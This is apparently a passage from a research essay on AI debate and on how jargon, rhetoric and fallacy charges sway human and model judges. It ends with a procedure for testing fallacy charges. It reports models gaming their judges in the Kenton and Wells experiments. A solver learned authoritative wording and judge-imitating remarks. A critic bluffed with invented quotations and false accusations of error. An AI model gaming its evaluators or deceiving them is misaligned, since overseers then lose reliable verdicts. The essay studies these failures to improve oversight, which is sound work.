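Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people to find out why jargon sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. One question was why scented candles would cause bladder cancer. The circular explanation was that burning them changes how bladder cells replicate, leading to bladder cancer. The complete explanation was that the candles release chemicals that can attach to a person's genetic material and damage it, so that cells replicate out of control. A partial explanation fell between the two.

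Each explanation came in a plain version, a version with jargon added, and a version in which jargon replaced some of the plain words. For instance, the jargon added to one circular explanation was "specifically, changing base excision repair". The table shows how much the jargon changed people's satisfaction with an explanation, on a seven-point scale.

| Explanation | Jargon added | Jargon in place of plain words |
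|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Partial | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 |

The two small negative numbers in the middle column could easily be chance. The other results are unfortunate for debate, since jargon raised ratings only for the circular explanations, which explained nothing. Complete explanations still scored higher than circular ones with jargon, though different people rated the two kinds. An honest debater with a real explanation can apparently use plain words without being rated lower.

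Cruz and Lombrozo think readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume the jargon fills it. When they asked people whether explanations had gaps, jargon made circular explanations seem much less incomplete and had a weaker effect on complete ones. Jargon made the source of both kinds of explanation seem more expert, so apparent expertise alone can't explain why only the circular ones became more satisfying. Made-up words such as "dryholysis" also worked, so readers didn't need to learn anything from the terms.

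If this account is right, technical language would make a bare fallacy charge more convincing. "Your argument is fallacious" clearly leaves out what is wrong with the argument, and a judge might assume that a Latin name for the fallacy supplies the explanation.

Jargon can also put readers off. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, tested 650 people and found that jargon made information about new technology harder to process, which increased resistance to persuasion. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (2025) reports that jargon did not reduce a source's credibility or apparent expertise, but communicators who avoided it seemed more honest and well-meaning.

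Huang and Wang (2024) tested corrections of misinformation about climate change. Jargon made the corrections less effective when readers had no particular instructions, but more effective when the experimenters had asked readers to focus on accuracy. Debate judges have much the same instruction, so telling them to be accurate may not protect them from jargon. Liu and colleagues studied pro-jargon bias in debates, using a definition that draws on work by Berrios, Hu and Vaid (2025) about jargon and misinformation. They estimated that jargon moved verdicts 7.2 percentage points towards the side using it, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

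### Model judges and the look of scholarship

Language models that judge answers can also be swayed by signs of authority. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked six models to choose the better of two answers, then asked again after adding a fake citation to one of them. The models changed their verdict in 13 to 34 per cent of cases.

Some of those verdicts would have changed anyway. When Ye and colleagues repeated the question without adding a citation, the models gave the same verdict 86 to 93 per cent of the time. Adding a fake citation lowered that rate from 91 to 66 per cent for ChatGPT, but only from 86 to 85 for GPT-4 Turbo. These figures count every changed verdict, including any that moved away from the answer with the citation. But the judges sometimes gave the fake citation as a reason for their choice. Invented books and quotations changed more verdicts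 than invented web addresses did.

Those models are now old, but *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 500 factual questions. Each model had to judge between a right answer in plain language and a wrong answer with fabricated citations, references to institutions and scholarly wording. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78.8 per cent of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2 per cent, and Gemma 4 26B only 51.0 per cent, which is close to chance.

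Yin and colleagues do not report how the judges did on the same pairs without the embellishments, so it is unclear how much the embellishments lowered accuracy. They also added the citations and the wording together, so the effect of the wording alone is unknown. In another of their tests, which used questions from the same collection, they made the wrong answers sound certain and the right ones hesitant. The three models scored 99.0, 92.4 and 92.8 per cent. The questions were therefore probably not too hard for them, and the embellishments are the likelier cause of most of the errors on the embellished pairs. Warning the judge about the bias, or having it review its own verdict, recovered some of the lost accuracy.

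An explanation doesn't have to look scholarly to mislead a model, though. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. On average, the models rejected 42.4 per cent of wrong answers when they saw only the answer, and 29.7 per cent when a plausible explanation came with it. With explanations, the models also rejected fewer right answers (12.6 per cent, down from 23.3), so the explanations mainly made them more lenient. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, however, rejected more wrong answers when given explanations.

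Deliberately persuasive arguments misled the judges no more than ordinary explanations did. Generic text that resembled an explanation but had no specific content made the judges slightly more likely to reject an answer. The human readers who were satisfied by made-up terms reacted differently, but the generic text did not test the effect of jargon. The results suggest that a judge who learns to see through fancy wording still has to check whether the plain content is true.

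### The plain-restatement test

Technical terms are often the shortest way to say something exact, so a judge shouldn't simply ignore them. The judge can instead restate the claim in plain words and check whether the restatement leaves out any evidence or inference. The judge should add whatever is missing, then give the original claim no more weight than the completed restatement. A judge who doesn't understand the claim well enough to restate it can ask the debater to do so.

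In a similar test, Cruz and Lombrozo had 512 people rate circular explanations with and without jargon, write their own explanations of the same things, and then rate the originals again. The advantage of jargon fell from about 1.1 points to about 0.5. In another experiment, it also shrank after people tried to answer a follow-up question that the circular explanation gave them no way to answer. Writing one's own explanation seems to help, but about half of the effect remained. The participants were not looking for what a restatement had left out, and doing that might work better or worse.

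Suppose that in the debate about the water filter, Alice adds that the county laboratory found harmful bacteria in the water before the filter went on and none afterwards. Bob replies, "*Argumentum ad verecundiam*. Institutional testimony cannot confer epistemic warrant on an empirical proposition." In plain words, he is saying, "You are relying on an authority, and an institution's word is no reason to believe a factual claim."

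This restatement leaves nothing out, because Bob gave no reason to distrust this laboratory, such as a contaminated sample or a payment from the filter's manufacturer. The plain version also makes the weakness of the objection easier to see. The objection would rule out every laboratory result that the judge had not personally reproduced.

Suppose Bob says instead, "The town installed the filter after its worst three months on record, so the fall may be regression to the mean." A judge who restated this as "Cases might have fallen anyway" would leave out Bob's reason for thinking so. Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme figures to be followed by more ordinary ones, even when nothing has changed. If the town usually had 40 cases in three months but had 80 just before the filter was installed, a fall by half would only bring it back to normal.

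A better restatement is "The town had an unusually bad spell just before the filter went on, and such spells tend to pass by themselves." The judge can check this, because Alice can produce the figures for earlier months and say whether the district on the old supply had a bad spell at the same time. If that district didn't, there was no reason to expect its cases to fall, and her comparison does not answer Bob's objection.

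## Whether debate still favours the truth when rhetoric moves the judge

In the experiments on jargon in explanations and abstracts, nobody argued back. In a debate, an opponent can point out that a technical phrase adds nothing, which might cancel its effect on the judge. Liu and colleagues, at Brown University, tested whether rhetoric (a way of arguing that can win votes without adding evidence) moves human judges even when both sides speak.

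### Debates about detective stories

Liu and colleagues used four short detective stories with known solutions, including one in which a necklace vanishes from a bedroom during a party. One language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side spoke three times, to set out the facts, to argue and to rebut. Neither side could invent facts, and the judges read the debate but not the story.

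Each story had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, for 68 debates in all. In each manipulated debate, a model rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles. The rewritten side accused the culprit in half of these debates and the innocent suspect in the other half, so Liu and colleagues could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

In the main study, 369 people each judged one debate. They earned $4.50, plus $0.50 if they sided with whoever accused the real culprit. The table shows how far each style moved verdicts towards the side that used it.

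| Style | What the debater did | Shift (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one fact from the opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used bad reasoning, such as a straw man or false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Put ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and gave an extra reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
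| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the pooled result is statistically significant. About 75 people judged each style, too few to reliably detect shifts of this size, so it is uncertain whether fallacies alone or jargon alone moved anyone.

The 8.6 points are half of a larger gap, since 66.9 per cent of judges chose the first speaker when that speaker used rhetoric and 49.7 per cent did when the second speaker used it. Moving the rhetoric from one side to the other changed about 17 verdicts in 100. In the plain debates, 70.8 per cent chose the first speaker, so rhetoric seems to have helped second speakers a lot and first speakers not at all. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so this imbalance may be due to chance.

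Few judges could tell which side was using rhetoric. When asked about bias after giving their verdicts, 55 per cent of those who read a manipulated debate said they had noticed some, compared with 49 per cent of those who read a plain one. Only 30 per cent identified the manipulated side, and 11 per cent identified the style. When the style was fallacies, 24 per cent identified the side and 8 per cent identified the style.

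Judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges. Recognising rhetoric may weaken it, or judges who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased, since they were asked about bias only after giving their verdict. Judges who said they were familiar with the relevant bias sided with the manipulated debater as often as those who weren't.

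Relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from rhetoric either. Liu and colleagues analysed explanations from 242 people. Those who relied on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, and the rest 46 per cent, but much of that difference came from the necklace story, in which the culprit's heels had marked the bedroom carpet. When one side used rhetoric, judges who relied on physical evidence still chose that side in 31 of 45 cases.

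### From committing fallacies to alleging them

The debaters in this study committed fallacies but did not accuse each other of any. A false charge could move judges more than a fallacious argument does, because it gives them a reason to distrust the other side, or less, because it may lead them to look back at what the other side said. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

Liu and colleagues also left the rhetoric unanswered. They kept the other side's turns word for word so that only the rewritten turns differed between versions. This isolates the effect well, but it meant that debaters whose positions had just been distorted went on as if nothing had happened. A real debater could have quoted the original position, and the shift might then have been smaller.

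The manipulated debates were also unusually good at moving judges. Liu and colleagues showed each one to six language models, kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way, and otherwise regenerated it. The 8.6 points therefore estimate the effect of rhetoric already selected for moving judges. This selection matters less for training than elsewhere, because training also selects whatever moves the judge, over many more attempts.

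The verbosity style is a poor example of rhetoric because it added a relevant reason and supporting facts. A judge who moves towards the side with more evidence may be judging properly. A rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that the other three styles together would still show a shift unlikely to be due to chance.

### When rhetoric cancels out

The reported figures imply that judges were right 51.4 per cent of the time in the plain debates and 51.5 per cent in the manipulated ones. Rhetoric helped the truth in half of the debates and hurt it in the other half, so it changed verdicts but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, and a researcher who measured only accuracy would have missed the effect.

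Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, introduced a general mathematical framework for debates of this kind, but a much smaller model can show when rhetoric cancels out. Suppose the honest debater has a *q* per cent chance of winning when both sides argue plainly, and rhetoric adds *r* percentage points for a debater who uses it. The honest debater's chance is then *q* + *r* if only the honest side uses rhetoric, *q* − *r* if only the dishonest side does, and *q* if both use it and it works equally well for both.

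The table sets *r* at 8.6. The first value of *q* comes from the plain detective debates, and the second comes from an experiment by Carro and colleagues described below. The third is invented.

| Who uses rhetoric | *q* = 51.4 | *q* = 57.6 | *q* = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 51.4 | 57.6 | 80.0 |
| Honest side only | 60.0 | 66.2 | 88.6 |
| Dishonest side only | 42.8 | 49.0 | 71.4 |
| Both, with equal effect | 51.4 | 57.6 | 80.0 |
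| Both, with half the effect for the honest side | 47.1 | 53.3 | 75.7 |

The reward favours the truth as long as the honest debater wins more than half the time. If only the dishonest debater uses rhetoric, the reward reverses when *r* is greater than *q* − 50. In the middle column, *q* − 50 is 7.6 points, so a shift of 8.6 is just enough to reverse the reward. In the right-hand column, the honest debater still wins easily. Adding and subtracting points is a simplification, and the statistical model that Liu and colleagues used would put the 71.4 nearer 73.5.

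Honest debaters may also use rhetoric, and dishonest debaters may not always use it. Suppose only the dishonest side uses it in a share *d* of debates, and only the honest side in a share *h*. The honest side then wins an average of *q* − *r*(*d* − *h*) per cent of debates. In the manipulated detective debates, *d* and *h* were both about one half, so the effects cancelled. For a judge with a *q* of 57.6, *d* would have to exceed *h* by 88 percentage points before the honest side's average fell below 50 per cent.

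Even when the effects cancel, each debater still has a reason to use rhetoric, because they gain 8.6 points by adding it whether or not the other debater does. The gain from being right depends on the judge. A debater who switches from the wrong answer to the right one raises the chance of winning from 100 − *q* to *q*, a gain of 2*q* − 100 points. That is 2.8 points in the left-hand column, 15.2 in the middle and 60 on the right. Rhetoric would therefore help a debater about three times as much as being right with the judges of the detective debates, but only about a seventh as much with the judges in the right-hand column.

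But rhetoric may not help both sides equally. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made circular explanations more satisfying but not complete ones, which suggests that rhetoric helps a debater more when their case is weak. If it helps the weaker case twice as much, as in the bottom row of the table, the honest debater loses on average in the left-hand column even though both sides are equally rhetorical. Rhetoric can also lower *q* by using up words that the honest debater needed for evidence.

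### How often judges get it right

The most important number in this model is *q*, and its value varies widely between experiments. In an influential early study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters, based on GPT-4 Turbo, drafted 16 versions of an argument and submitted the best one. Debate helped both human and model judges, and the humans were more accurate.

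In that experiment, making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. Under the model, persuasiveness must have helped the honest side more, probably because the honest debater had better passages to quote. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves, so some of the gain probably came from debaters finding evidence the judges lacked.

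Carro and colleagues tested judges who lacked knowledge rather than access to a text. They wrote pairs of statements on ten technical subjects. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. About half the human judges began with a mistaken belief about the general subject, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

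Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it, a statistically significant gain. Among judges who heard a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. This is good evidence that people learned something from the debates, but weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differed by only 8.9 points, and chance could easily produce that difference in groups of about 92 and 80 people, the sizes the percentages imply.

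When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several people and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Judges in their experiments were right 61.3 per cent of the time overall, but 74.0 per cent of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. In the detective debates, by contrast, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and confident judges were somewhat more likely to side with the manipulated debater. The two studies differed in many ways, but relying on a judge's confidence would be risky where one side may be using rhetoric.

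Results for model judges were mixed. Accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 and fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent for the small open model Gemma-3-4B. It also fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop might be due to chance. For most of the other models, accuracy hardly changed. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models already knew many of the answers.

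They also instructed some model judges to start from a mistaken belief. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate lowered these judges' accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent and raised the accuracy of judges with a correct belief from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent. Each group seems to have taken from the debate whatever supported its starting belief. The judges had instructions to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so some of this may be the judges doing as they were told.

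### Checking a criticism and trusting it

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem and defended it. A second copy of that model, the critic, was free to agree or disagree with the solution and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer.

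Elasky and colleagues scored judges by averaging their accuracy on right solutions and their accuracy on wrong ones. Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. One of the gains halved, to 7.3 points, when the judge had a simpler prompt. The critic helped mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. For the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and rejected right ones about as often.

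Two features distinguished the pairs that improved. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did its own checking. In these pairs, the judge checked independently in 78 to 100 per cent of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, and in at least 91 per cent when a critic took part. In one of the other pairs, the rate fell from 82 per cent under consultancy to 31 per cent when a critic took part. That judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. The two features always occurred together and there were only five pairs, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

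*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a case where a judge checked the criticism. The proposer's program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) with *n* points. Each point has a subtree, made up of itself and everything below it, and the sizes of all the subtrees had to add up to a given number *s*. The program declared the task impossible only when *s* was less than *n*. Without the critic, the judge tried the sample cases and accepted the program.

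The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, reached when every other point hangs directly from the top one. The top point's subtree then has size *n*, and the other *n* − 1 subtrees each have size 1. With three points, the total must be at least 5, but the program would go ahead when asked for a total of 3. The judge worked out the minimum, tried that case and rejected the program.

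In the other example, a program gave the right answer whenever *n* was at least 1 but the wrong one when *n* was 0, and the critic said so. The judge drew up a table of checks, wrongly wrote in it that the program had a special rule for 0, and confidently rejected the criticism. The table would have looked like careful verification to anyone who read only the verdict.

These criticisms resemble legitimate fallacy charges. Each one addressed the proposer's program and named a case where it would fail, whereas a bare label such as "hasty generalisation" would have given the judge nothing to test. But the judges had little practice with false accusations, because the critic's mistakes were mostly failures to object, and trusting a critic is safer when it has no reason to invent objections.

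That may also explain why later speeches made no difference, since a reply has less to correct when most objections are sound. Judges who saw only the solution and the first criticism did as well as judges who saw a full debate, and on the successful pairs judges reached the same verdict in both formats 94 to 99 per cent of the time.

In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct final answers through illogical steps. A critic who points out such a step is making a legitimate charge, but it could mislead a judge who is assessing the final answer.

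### Training debaters against a fixed judge

The detective debates involved deliberate rhetoric, and Elasky and colleagues used debaters that had not been trained to debate. Training could make debaters more honest or better at exploiting the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy from such training, after an earlier attempt had produced no significant improvement. They trained a model by having it debate copies of itself about texts the judge could not see.

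*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) is more pessimistic. According to Carro and colleagues, it argues that a dishonest debater can win if the judge makes systematic errors, and it suggests juries as a remedy. Suppose a false charge fools each judge 40 per cent of the time. If seven judges err independently, it fools a majority only 29 per cent of the time. But if all seven always make the same errors, the jury is no better than one judge.

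Carro and colleagues found signs of this in their panels of model judges. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models, but it did not help panels of seven copies of one model. In the panels of identical models, lone dissenters gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The diverse judges also had different assigned personalities, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped.

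The training result closest to the misuse of fallacy charges is by Wells and colleagues (2026). According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, with one copy writing solutions, another criticising them and a weaker model judging. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason, which makes the result harder to apply to tasks that are difficult for the model.

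Models can also learn to persuade without being right outside debate. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that training a model against its own verdicts makes its answers more convincing but no more correct. The useful comparison is therefore between debate and training that uses the same judge without an opponent.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind made that comparison on harder problems, like those in a competition for strong high-school students. Using the setup described earlier, they had the judge decide whether Alice's final answer was right. In the comparison runs, the same judge assessed Alice's solution without hearing from Bob, the critic. Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

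Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. She learned to sound authoritative and to include remarks written to look like the judge's own, and the judge's reviews became shorter and more superficial. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level, and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that figure and the peak without Bob.

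The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because on tasks with no answer key nobody can see when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou got a less encouraging result from a related method, prover–estimator debate, which aims to stop debaters from winning with arguments too complicated to check. They trained models on questions about long texts and reported that the incentives failed, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

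### What the critic learned

In the Google DeepMind experiment, Bob was rewarded for the judge's votes against Alice, and he made both legitimate and misused charges. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, which the judge found convincing. He also learned to complain about ambiguities in the wording of a problem, which sometimes won him a few votes but rarely a majority. He often conceded that Alice was right early in training, but rarely did by the end. Kenton and colleagues tried telling him to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, but this did not change his behaviour.

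Length limits were essential because in preliminary runs without them, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to hack the judge unless the designers restrict them. A drawback of the limit is that some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

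They also tested a weaker judge, with its private reasoning switched off and its response limited to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, Bob relied mostly on bluffs. He attributed invented quotations to Alice or falsely said that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. These are distorted-target charges, which a judge could catch by checking the transcript.

When Alice could reply, the weak judge paid more attention to the mathematical details, and her accuracy rose substantially, close to what she achieved with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues had found rebuttals useless, but their critic seldom invented flaws. When a critic does invent them, a reply may help the judge see where to look. Alice did not argue especially well in her replies, though. She used capital letters and accused Bob in turn.

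When Kenton and colleagues instructed Bob to mislead the weak judge, he accused Alice of arithmetic errors she hadn't made. The judge believed him, so its verdicts became less accurate, and training did not correct this. Yet Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. This may be because Bob's bluffs lowered her reward whether she was right or wrong, so being right still got her more reward.

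In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues defend letting Bob, the critic, be partisan. They compare him to a motivated defence lawyer and accept that he may lie, because users see only Alice's first answer after training and Bob's honesty matters only through its effect on hers. The researchers were still disappointed by his arguments, which included bold type, capitals and demands that the judge recognise a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". If Bob can win this way, he has less need to find real flaws, and Alice is under less pressure to remove them.

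This defence is strongest for mathematics, where the judge can often work through the disputed step. In research or policy questions, the judge may have no comparable way to check a charge, and Kenton and colleagues expect merely plausible arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones. The arrangement also treats Bob as disposable, but Bob and Alice are the same model in different roles, and it is an open question whether habits rewarded in Bob's role affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

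In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues gave Bob the correct answers as a training signal, but this was not enough to solve the problem. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately when that was his only task. When his reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy and hard to change. Kenton and colleagues suggest that rules in the judge's instructions might reduce the hacking, but they have not yet shown which rules would work.

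## Using argumentation schemes and critical questions to test a charge

Philosophers have catalogued common patterns of argument and listed, for each pattern, the questions that someone making a good argument of that kind can answer. A judge can use these lists to work out what a fallacy charge alleges and what would make it true. Whether this makes judges more accurate is an empirical question.

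### Schemes and their questions

The patterns, which Walton called argumentation schemes, support their conclusions only provisionally. If all you know about an animal is that it is a bird, you can reasonably conclude that it flies, but that conclusion no longer holds once you learn that it is a penguin. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible. Godden and Walton (2007) note in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* that scholars had until recently classed many defeasible patterns as fallacies, although arguments that follow them often do support their conclusions.

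Walton's 1996 book covers about thirty argumentation schemes. For each one, he supplies critical questions and at least one real or invented case, according to *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998). Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno published a larger catalogue in 2008, and much of the later work uses it.

The scheme for argument from expert opinion has two premises and a conclusion:

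- **Major premise:** Source E is an expert in a subject S, and proposition A belongs to that subject.
- **Minor premise:** E asserts that A is true.
- **Conclusion:** A is true.

Walton (2010), in *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, reprints the six critical questions from the 2008 catalogue. For each question, the right-hand column adds an invented failure from the water filter debate.

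| Name | Critical question | How an argument might fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert source? | The "epidemiologist" qualified last month. |
| Field | Is E an expert in the field that A is in? | The expert is a dentist. |
| Opinion | What did E assert that implies A? | The expert said only that filters can help. |
| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable as a source? | The expert has faked results before. |
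| Consistency | Is A consistent with what other experts assert? | Others who studied the town disagree. |
| Backup evidence | Is E's assertion based on evidence? | The expert never saw the town's figures. |

The 2008 catalogue also has more detailed questions about expert opinion, listed in *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024). Two suit AI debate well: whether anyone can check the expert's words against the original source, and whether the expert used technical terms without explaining them.

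Godden and Walton trace the questions to three general standards for a good argument. Its premises should be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to support it. The field question tests whether the major premise is acceptable, and the consistency question tests whether one expert's word is enough. An argument is doubtful if its proponent cannot answer one of the questions, but it can still be bad if they answer all six, because the list covers only the usual ways appeals to experts go wrong.

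Other schemes have their own critical questions. Alice's argument about the filter goes from correlation to cause. Illness fell when the filter went on, so she concludes that the filter reduced it. The judge should ask whether the correlation is real, whether it could be a coincidence, and whether a third factor could explain both. Another scheme goes from a known cause to its effect, as in "There are bacteria in the water, so people will fall ill." For that scheme, Calvo Figueras and Agerri suggest asking how strong the generalisation is and whether anything else in this case could interfere.

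Alice might argue from analogy that the same filter worked in a neighbouring town, so it worked here. The judge should ask whether the filter did work there, whether the towns are alike in the respect that matters, and whether other differences weaken the comparison. The judge might also ask whether the filter failed in a third town similar to the neighbouring one.

A slippery slope argument claims that a first step will lead through a series of others to a disaster. The judge should ask which steps the arguer has stated, which are missing, and which link is weakest. Such arguments can seem stronger than they are because each step may be likely while the whole series is not. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the series has only about a 33 per cent chance of ending in the disaster.

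### From a fallacy label to a failed question

Walton thinks many fallacies come from mental shortcuts. "An expert says so, therefore it is true" is a useful rule when time is short and often gives the right answer, but it leaves out every question in the table. A person who follows the shortcut when one of those questions has a bad answer commits a fallacy, and the argument still seems good because it looks like the ones that usually work.

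On this account, a fallacy and a sound argument can use the same scheme and differ only in whether they contain an answer to a critical question. In Alice's case, only the version that mentions the other district contains an answer to the question about a third factor. That version is a matched valid argument for the weak one, meaning a sound argument that uses the same scheme and contains the answer the fallacy lacks.

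A complete fallacy charge therefore consists of a scheme and a critical question that the argument fails. The table gives a typical failed question for some familiar labels. Walton connects the labels to the schemes.

| Label | Scheme | A question the argument might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | Expert opinion | Is this the expert's field? |
| Post hoc | Correlation to cause | Could a third factor explain both? |
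| False analogy | Analogy | Do the differences undermine the comparison? |
| Slippery slope | Slippery slope | Will each step really lead to the next? |
| Appeal to ignorance | Lack of evidence | Would a search have found the evidence? |
| Appeal to popularity | Popular opinion | Is there good reason to doubt the common view? |
| Ad hominem | Personal attack | Does the person's reliability matter here? |

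A label alone usually identifies the argumentation scheme but not the critical question that the argument failed. "Appeal to authority" could stand for any of six complaints about an expert. Hinton and Wagemans (2025), in *Two-Tier Fallacy Theory*, object to traditional names because every rejected argument of a certain form gets called a "slippery slope", and nobody learns what was wrong with it. They propose naming a fallacy after the question that the argument failed. People who disagree about the verdict can then see where they disagree.

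In Walton's account, a debater can commit a fallacy by overlooking a critical question or by trying to stop the other side from asking one. If Bob asks what an expert's opinion rests on and Alice replies, "You're not a doctor, are you?", she is treating the expert as beyond question. Walton considers this worse than citing an expert in the wrong field. A judge should therefore check whether the defender is dodging critical questions, as well as whether the accuser is misusing them.

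### A procedure for the judge

These ideas suggest five steps for a judge who meets a fallacy charge.

1. Find the argument in the transcript, in the words of the debater who made it.
2. Identify its scheme from those words.
3. Have the accuser name the critical question that the argument fails, and say why it fails.
4. Look for an answer anywhere in the debate.
5. Decide how much support the conclusion loses.

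At the first step, the judge can catch an accuser who has distorted the argument. The second step comes before the third because, according to Hinton and Wagemans, people tend to choose the scheme that fits the fault they already suspect. A judge who has just read "false analogy" is likely to look for an analogy. If the argument turns out to be an appeal to an expert, Bob may still have a point, but he has to explain it without that label.

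The fourth step covers the whole debate because Alice may have answered the question before Bob raised it. In the filter debate, she had already mentioned the other district when Bob accused her of relying on timing alone. If the judge can't find an answer and Alice still has a turn left, she should have the chance to give one.

The fifth step is easy to skip because people often treat a fallacy as a reason to throw an argument out. Hinton and Wagemans complain that fallacy labels lead people to do this even when the flaw only weakens the argument. *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (2007) distinguishes making a decision, as a court must, from raising or lowering one's confidence in a claim. A debate judge has to do both. Each successful charge should change the judge's confidence by some amount, and the verdict then depends on which answer is more likely overall.

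The following example applies this to an expert's opinion, using invented numbers. Suppose the judge initially thinks the filter is as likely to have worked as not. A competent epidemiologist would say "it worked" 90 per cent of the time if it had and 10 per cent of the time if it hadn't. Hearing the epidemiologist say "it worked" therefore multiplies the odds that it did by 9, raising the judge's confidence from 50 to 90 per cent. Someone outside the field might say "it worked" 60 per cent of the time if it had and 50 per cent if it hadn't. That opinion multiplies the odds by only 1.2, raising the judge's confidence from 50 to about 55 per cent.

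If Bob shows that the supposed epidemiologist is an outsider, the judge's confidence should therefore fall from 90 to about 55 per cent. It shouldn't fall to 10, because a worthless opinion in favour of the filter isn't evidence against it. Any other support Alice has given still counts.

Judges rarely have such numbers. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (Grossi and Modgil, 2018) ranks arguments without them, by counting attacks and the replies to those attacks. For example, if the case against a suspect rests on motive and opportunity, the presumption of innocence is better defended by replies on both points than by a reply on only one. In an AI debate, though, a judge who counted objections without weighing them would give Bob a reason to make as many as possible.

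A judge who writes down the scheme, the question and the answer also leaves a record that others can check. Chang and Chang (2026) propose in *TRACE* that AI systems keep such records for their reasoning in general, but they have not yet tested whether doing so improves decisions. A neat record can still contain mistakes, as did the judge's table of checks that Elasky and colleagues describe.

### The same label, used well and badly

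Suppose Alice says, "Professor Lind, who has designed water systems for thirty years, says the filter reduced the illness." Bob replies, "That's an appeal to authority. Lind is an engineer, and what made people ill is a medical question."

In another version of the debate, Alice says, "Dr Mensah, the county epidemiologist, studied every reported case and concluded that the filter reduced the illness." Bob replies, "That's an appeal to authority. Experts are often wrong, and a claim has to stand on its own merits."

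The table applies the five steps to both charges.

| Step | Lind, the engineer | Mensah, the epidemiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Lind says the filter reduced illness, so it did. | Mensah says the filter reduced illness, so it did. |
| Scheme | Expert opinion | Expert opinion |
| Failed question | Field: Lind's expertise is not in disease. | Bob names none. |
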